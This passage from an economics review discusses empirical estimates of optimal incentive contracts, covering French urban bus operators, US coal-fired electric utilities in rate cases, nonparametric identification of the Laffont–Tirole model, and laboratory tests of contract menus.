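All seven of the listed cities with cost-plus contracts would gain from switching to the optimal menu, even if they knew only the distribution. All seven with fixed prices would lose, because their present contracts leave the operator less rent than the menu would. Gagnepain and Ivaldi conclude that the fixed-price cities know more about their operators than the distribution, and that fixed prices may require well-informed regulators. This is plausible, but a city that happened to underpay its operator would also look well informed, because the calculation counts the operator's loss as money saved for taxpayers.

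Gagnepain and Ivaldi recommend that cities that still have cost-plus contracts let the operator choose between cost-plus and a fixed price, the menu that Rogerson and Garrett study. Gagnepain and Ivaldi's estimates support the view that this menu is better than cost-plus alone, but they don't show that it is better than a menu with more options.

### Power companies in and out of rate cases

Abito (2019), in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Optimal Incentive Regulation*, studies American electric utilities with coal plants between 1988 and 1999. He observes the same utilities under strong and weak incentives, which avoids comparing different suppliers. A state commission set each utility's prices in a hearing called a rate case, mostly passing on the operating costs the utility reported. Prices then stayed roughly fixed until the next rate case, usually two or three years later, and the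 utility kept whatever it saved in the meantime.

Operating costs were 4–6% higher during a rate case than in the year after it, and the plants needed 4–6% more fuel to produce the same amount of electricity. Abito assumes that a utility makes no effort during a rate case and the efficient level of effort between rate cases. Abito can then infer the distribution of innate costs from costs during rate cases, and effort from the drop afterwards.

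A utility might also ask for a rate case because its costs happen to be high, and they would then fall again without any effort. Abito replies that rate cases are mainly about capital, since 80% of what commissions disallow concerns the utility's investments and its return on them. He also corrects statistically for the timing of rate cases, but admits the correction depends heavily on the mathematical forms he assumes. Only 26 utilities completed at least two rate cases in his estimation period.

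Abito calculates that Laffont and Tirole's optimal contract would raise social welfare by $686 million a year compared with full reimbursement, equivalent to an 11% cut in electricity prices. This assumes that each dollar of public money costs society $1.30 and each ton of sulphur dioxide does $100 of damage. A single fixed price that every utility accepts would reduce the costs of production and pollution control by another $203 million, but it would raise rents so much that welfare would be $318 million lower than under the optimal contract.

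The $686 million probably overstates the combined gain to the utilities' customers and owners over actual regulation. Under full reimbursement utilities make no effort, whereas in Abito's model they work efficiently between rate cases. But Abito shows that if their effort in those years was below the efficient level, his method overestimates the burden of effort and so underestimates the gain from the optimal contract.

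Abito also tries a menu of one fixed price and full reimbursement. The best such menu gives the fixed price to the more efficient three quarters of utilities and reimburses the rest. It achieves at least 65% of the optimal contract's gain for any cost of public funds between $1 and $2 per dollar. This figure is not directly comparable with Rogerson's 75%, which was for a buyer who minimises payments and faces uniformly distributed costs. But Abito's result shows that a simple menu can do fairly well with an estimated cost distribution.

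### What costs reveal about effort

The French and American estimates both infer the distribution F from periods or places where incentives were weak. Both find that most suppliers are fairly efficient and a few are much less so. In France, for example, 36 of the 59 operators have an inefficiency below 0.2, while nine are above 0.5. Garrett's 2021 bound on the buyer's saving can be calculated from F alone.

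Learning ψ is harder, because even cost data from suppliers that had a reason to save may not be enough to determine it. Suppose every supplier in the running example cuts its cost by $500,000 under a fixed price. If its burden is e², the net gain k is $250,000. If the burden is 90 cents for every dollar saved, up to $500,000 of savings, k is $50,000, and if it is 10 cents, k is $450,000. The buyer would observe the same costs in all three cases, because the supplier's accounts don't record the burden of effort.

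Both studies therefore assume an exponential form for ψ and estimate how steep it is. Differences in network size also provide some evidence, since a 1% saving is worth more to a large network than to a small one. If large networks save only slightly more in percentage terms, ψ must rise steeply. But this comparison works only if all suppliers have the same ψ.

A buyer who offers a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement could learn k more directly. In the example, suppliers accept a price of $1 million if their innate cost is below $1 million plus k. Because costs are uniform between $1 million and $2 million, 5% of suppliers accept if k is $50,000, 25% if it is $250,000 and 45% if it is $450,000. A buyer who knows F can work out k from the share who accept. But suppliers might refuse a profitable price if they expected the buyer to use their answer against them in the next contract.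 The French data contain no such choices because the cities did not offer them.

In both industries, strong incentives reduce measured costs by around 5%, far less than in the running example. The utilities' incentives last only a few years, so their measured response may miss savings that need new equipment or a reorganisation. If the long-run response is just as small, the choice between an optimal menu and a simple one matters less than the percentages in the theory suggest, because the gain from either would be small.

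### Recovering the whole model from data

Perrigne and Vuong (2011), in *Nonparametric Identification of a Contract Model With Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, prove that one can recover both the distribution of innate costs and the disutility of effort from sufficiently rich data, without assuming a particular form for either. They use Laffont and Tirole's model, extended to include random shocks to demand, cost and payments. They can also recover the cost of public funds if they have an additional variable that serves as an instrument.

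The proof depends on the buyer having offered the optimal contract. Suppose a supplier in the running example chose to bear half of its costs and delivered at $1 million. The records would fit either an innate cost of $1.25 million and savings of $250,000, or an innate cost of $1.4 million and savings of $400,000. But if the buyer chose the menu optimally, the share that each supplier bears also reflects the buyer's trade-off between effort and rent, which provides the extra equation needed to tell them apart.

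Let p be the fraction of suppliers with lower innate costs than a given supplier, and let s(p), C(p) and e(p) be that supplier's share, final cost and effort. Its innate cost is C + e, so F/f equals p(C′ + e′). Since s = ψ′(e), ψ″ equals s′/e′. Putting both into the condition for optimal effort, 1 − ψ′ = (F/f)ψ″, and solving for e′ gives

e′ = p s′C′ / (1 − s − p s′).

Everything on the right-hand side is observable. In the example, s = 1 − 2p and C = 0.5 + 2p for the half of suppliers that have an incentive, so e′ = −1. Effort falls by $10,000 from one percentile of suppliers to the next. A supplier that bears none of its costs makes no effort, so the analyst can start from that supplier and calculate the others' effort, and then their innate costs and ψ.

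If the buyer was wrong about ψ, the same calculation gives wrong answers. Suppose the buyer designs the menu for a burden of e² but the true burden is 2e². The lowest-cost supplier saves $167,000, but an analyst who assumes that the menu is optimal would infer about $199,000. The analyst could suspect the error in this case, because the lowest-cost supplier chooses to bear only two thirds of its costs, and under an optimal menu it would bear all of them. Perrigne and Vuong derive restrictions that data from their model must satisfy, so an analyst can sometimes reject the assumption of optimality.

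Abito notes that the framework allows real contracts to differ from the optimal one, but only in ways unrelated to the supplier's cost and the other features being estimated. A buyer who doesn't know ψ, or who deliberately plans for the worst case, would violate this condition. The method therefore assumes that buyers have the knowledge Garrett's buyer lacks, and it cannot show whether real buyers have it. *The provision of wage incentives* (2020), a study of pay contracts, develops an alternative method for recovering the distribution of private types that could also apply to regulatory contracts.

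### Menus in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the costs and probabilities themselves instead of inferring them from accounts. Hoppe and Schmitz (2015), in *Do sellers offer menus of contracts to separate buyer types*, tested the basic theory of menus with 954 participants. A seller makes an offer to a buyer who has private information, which reverses the roles in procurement, but the reasoning is the same.

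The theory predicts that private information may reduce total surplus in the bad state but not in the good one, just as the city's best bus contract is efficient only for the lowest-cost operator. Hoppe and Schmitz find that their results largely support the theory.

Their experiment is evidence that people can understand and use menus, so confusion about how menus work probably isn't the only reason they are rare in practice. But the side making the offer knew the odds, as the basic theory assumes. The experiment also involved hidden information without hidden effort, so it doesn't show how a buyer would deal with not knowing ψ, the supplier's burden of effort. To test the robust variants, an experimenter would have to withhold the odds or ψ from buyers and see whether they switch to contracts such as a minimum order or a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement.
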